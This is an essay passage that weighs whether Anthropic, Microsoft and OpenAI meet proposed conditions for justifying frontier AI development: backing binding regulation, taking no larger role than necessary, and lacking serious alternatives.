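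General support for regulation commits a company to less than support for rules that would bind the company itself. In the 2015 email that proposed what became OpenAI, Altman promised to "aggressively support all regulation", and a month later he suggested delaying a letter on the subject until the project was under way. Anthropic has gone much further by proposing a waiting period that would hold back the leading company most, but the draft bill it promoted in Congress was far weaker.

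Amodei has also said that a group of democratic governments might one day share oversight of the technology. He told CBS in September that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone. On binding rules, Anthropic partly meets the condition.

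Microsoft has done less. It supports stricter rules in general, but its main request is for a regulator of open-weight models, most of which come from other companies. But Microsoft began licensing the weights of its own models to customers in November, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*, so a broadly written rule might apply to it too.

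**No larger role than necessary.** Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021, and its listing raised about 650 times as much. Some growth was unavoidable because frontier research became much more expensive, but Anthropic has not shown that its aims require it to lead. Sun expects it to spend the new money on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". In its favour, it gave up the Pentagon contract and held Mythos back for months, though these decisions limited only how people could use its models, not how capable it made them.

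Microsoft fails this condition by its own description. A company that wanted to prove that limited, controllable AI can succeed could build only specialised models, and most of the models Microsoft released in November are specialised. But The Indian Express reports that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose frontier model, and its stated mission is to have the best models in the world.

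**No serious alternative.** Microsoft clearly fails this condition, because it could pursue much the same safety aims through the models it already licenses and hosts. Anthropic has fewer options, but it has had some. According to Dubach, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the post of chief executive or a merger after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he declined both. Dubach sees the refusal as a sacrifice that proves Amodei put safety first. But the argument gave Amodei a reason to want a merger, which would have removed a competitor from the race, although he may have doubted that he could make OpenAI careful. Staying slightly behind the leaders is harder now that Anthropic has promised to spend so much on computing, but a company that gives up an alternative by its own choice can't fairly cite the lack of one as a justification.

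Newcomers would struggle to meet these conditions. OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 could not have shown outside evidence of safety, because neither had yet built anything for outsiders to examine. Applied strictly, the conditions would have left Google in the lead, which Altman and Musk wanted to prevent. A new company could instead meet them gradually, by building models behind the frontier, letting outsiders test them and moving closer only as the evidence accumulates.
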